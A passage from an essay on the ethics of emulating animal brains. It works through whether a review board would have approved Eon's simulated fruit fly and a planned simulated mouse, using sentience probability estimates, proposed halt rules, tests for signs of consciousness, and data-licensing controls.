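The sample clause requires approval for a model that has more than 14,000 neurons and connects regions neuron by neuron. Both flies meet that description, as does the bodiless model of 2024, so Shiu's team would have needed approval two years before the video. If a board had refused, biologists would have lost some discoveries. For example, the model predicted that a group of taste neurons that researchers had linked to an attraction to salt would instead suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed it.

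A board might well have rejected the project. Suppose its members put the chance that living flies are sentient at 10%, and the chance that such a crude copy would keep whatever makes them sentient at 1%. The chance that the copy is sentient is then 0.1%, assuming computers can be sentient at all. The functionalist on the board thinks there is a 60% chance that they can be, which lowers the figure to 0.06%. The undecided member thinks there is a 25% chance, which lowers it to 0.025%. Both figures are above the 0.01% limit, so two of the five members would be opposed and the project couldn't get the four votes it needs.

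These inputs are invented, and the result depends most on the 1%. The undecided member would approve the model if they thought the chance that it kept the relevant features was below one in 250. Someone could defend a figure that low by pointing to the model's silent neurons and its lack of hunger, hormones and memory. It would be harder to defend for a later version that added hunger, hormones and memory and made the silent neurons active.

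Metzinger's moratorium might have covered Eon more directly, because it applies to researchers who knowingly risk creating consciousness. Eon's chief executive says that his simulated fly is conscious in a limited sense, so he can hardly claim to be unaware of the risk.

### Which signs did anyone test for?

Eon reported no test for consciousness, and the game projects seem to have had none either. Some of the existing evidence is still relevant to the halt rule, under which behaviour counts only if a version of the simulation with scrambled connections doesn't show it.

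The walking should not count as evidence of consciousness, since the body's controllers produced it. The feeding response is better evidence, because nobody had trained the model to feed, and MN9 almost never fired when Shiu's team shuffled the connection strengths. A strong bitter taste also stopped the model from responding to sugar, as it does in living flies. A fixed chain of inhibition can produce this effect, even though it looks a little like weighing a reward against a threat, and people have many reflexes that work without any feeling. A board would have to decide beforehand whether to count a reflex as a sign of consciousness, and it probably should not.

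Learning from punishment would be more worrying, so the *Doom* fly deserves a closer look. Calling two neurons "punishment neurons" doesn't make their activity unpleasant. If the fly doesn't learn to avoid damage, the pulse isn't working as a punishment. If it does learn, even in new situations, and a scrambled version doesn't after the same number of games, the board should count that as one sign.

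Researchers could easily calculate a version of the perturbational complexity index for either fly, but they would struggle to interpret it. In a network with no background activity, the index would mostly measure how far an artificial pulse spreads.

### What a halt would have meant

Eon described its fly as a platform for research and demonstration, so pausing it would only have delayed some experiments and perhaps some publicity. Deleting a run would have destroyed almost nothing. The brain model has no plasticity, so it keeps no lasting record of what happened to it. Once the stimulation stops, its activity probably dies away and it returns to its starting state.

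The *Doom* fly is different because its history is stored in the strengths of the connections that the punishments have changed. Someone who stopped it would need to save those strengths to resume the same run. As a less drastic safeguard, Wormuth could disconnect the punishment pulse and let the fly keep playing, losing only an attempt at learning that hasn't yet worked.

Eon's promise of a rich environment resembles Sandberg's proposals for virtual animals, and Andregg names Sandberg among the company's advisers. The intention is good, but a richer environment would do little for a fly that remembers nothing and whose vision barely affects its behaviour. If the fly could suffer, Eon would help it more by leaving out bitter tastes and threats. The company has already linked approaching objects to escape neurons in its bodiless model, and it was considering giving the simulated body an escape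 response.

### Who could have stopped them?

By March 2026, probably nobody outside Eon could have enforced a limit on its fruit fly simulation. The connectome, the brain model and the simulated body were already public, and a network of this size runs on a single graphics processor. Eon announced its result on social media and its own website, so no journal editor could demand proof of review. Its investors and advisers could have objected, but advisers can't order a company to stop.

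Outsiders had more influence earlier. The 2024 model came from university and institute laboratories, whose funders could have attached conditions to their grants. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Wellcome Trust and Britain's Medical Research Council, which paid for the male connectome, could have done the same. But HHMI Janelia put a nearly finished version of the connectome online on 3 October 2025, eleven months before the games, under a CC-BY licence, which lets anyone use the data for any purpose if they credit the source.

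Stricter licence terms on a future connectome might influence even hobbyists. The maker of the *Super Mario 64* project evidently took care over the game's copyright. Webb notes that users have to supply their own copy of the game, and he finds it ironic that Nintendo has more rights over Mario than the fly has over its connectome. Code-hosting sites could also remove simulations that broke a connectome's licence, though they couldn't reach copies on people's own computers.

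Restricting the data would also have hindered the thousands of biologists who can use the map without asking permission. Janelia's director, Nelson Spruston, said the games demonstrated "the power of open science". Because the fly's sentience is so doubtful and the model so crude, closing the data would probably have done more harm than good. A licence that required users to register any simulation with learning or punishment would have been more proportionate.

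### The planned mouse

Wissner-Gross was optimistic about the engineering when he wrote that, after the fly, the mouse is a question "of scale, not of kind". Eon built its fly from a complete connectome, but microscopists have mapped only about 0.2% of a mouse's brain, and Google's researchers plan to map only part of the rest. If Eon keeps to its two-year schedule, it will almost certainly have to estimate most of the wiring, as Blue Brain did.

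The change matters morally for more than its scale, because few people doubt that living mice can suffer. Suppose the board members raise their estimate of the chance that the living animal is sentient from 10% to nearly 100% and keep their other figures the same.

| Board member | Eon's fly | Planned mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalist | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| Undecided member | 0.025% | 0.25% |
| IIT supporter | 0.005% | 0.05% |

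All three now reject the model, even assuming it is as crude a copy as the simulated fly. A better copy would raise every figure.

Eon could ask for the exemption for models that replace animal experiments. If it showed that its simulated mouse spared 100 living mice, it would be allowed about 1,600 runs under the functionalist's estimate. Tuning runs would count toward that total, and a model with 70 million neurons and mostly estimated wiring could use them all before producing any results. Eon would also have to show that its results held for living mice, and a video can't establish that.

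Researchers would have better signs to look for in a simulated mouse, since they know much more about how mice behave in pain and have measured how the complexity of rodents' brain activity changes under anaesthetic. A halt would also matter more, because a simulated mouse that could learn would have a history to lose, and an experiment that hurt it might leave it with lasting fear.

The greatest difference is that outsiders could still set conditions on the data, because nobody has yet made a complete mouse connectome. Eon says it is drafting a framework for judging the fidelity of emulations and will ask for comments. Critics could ask the company to add to it a list of signs that would make Eon pause the mouse emulation, and to name someone outside the company who could order the pause.
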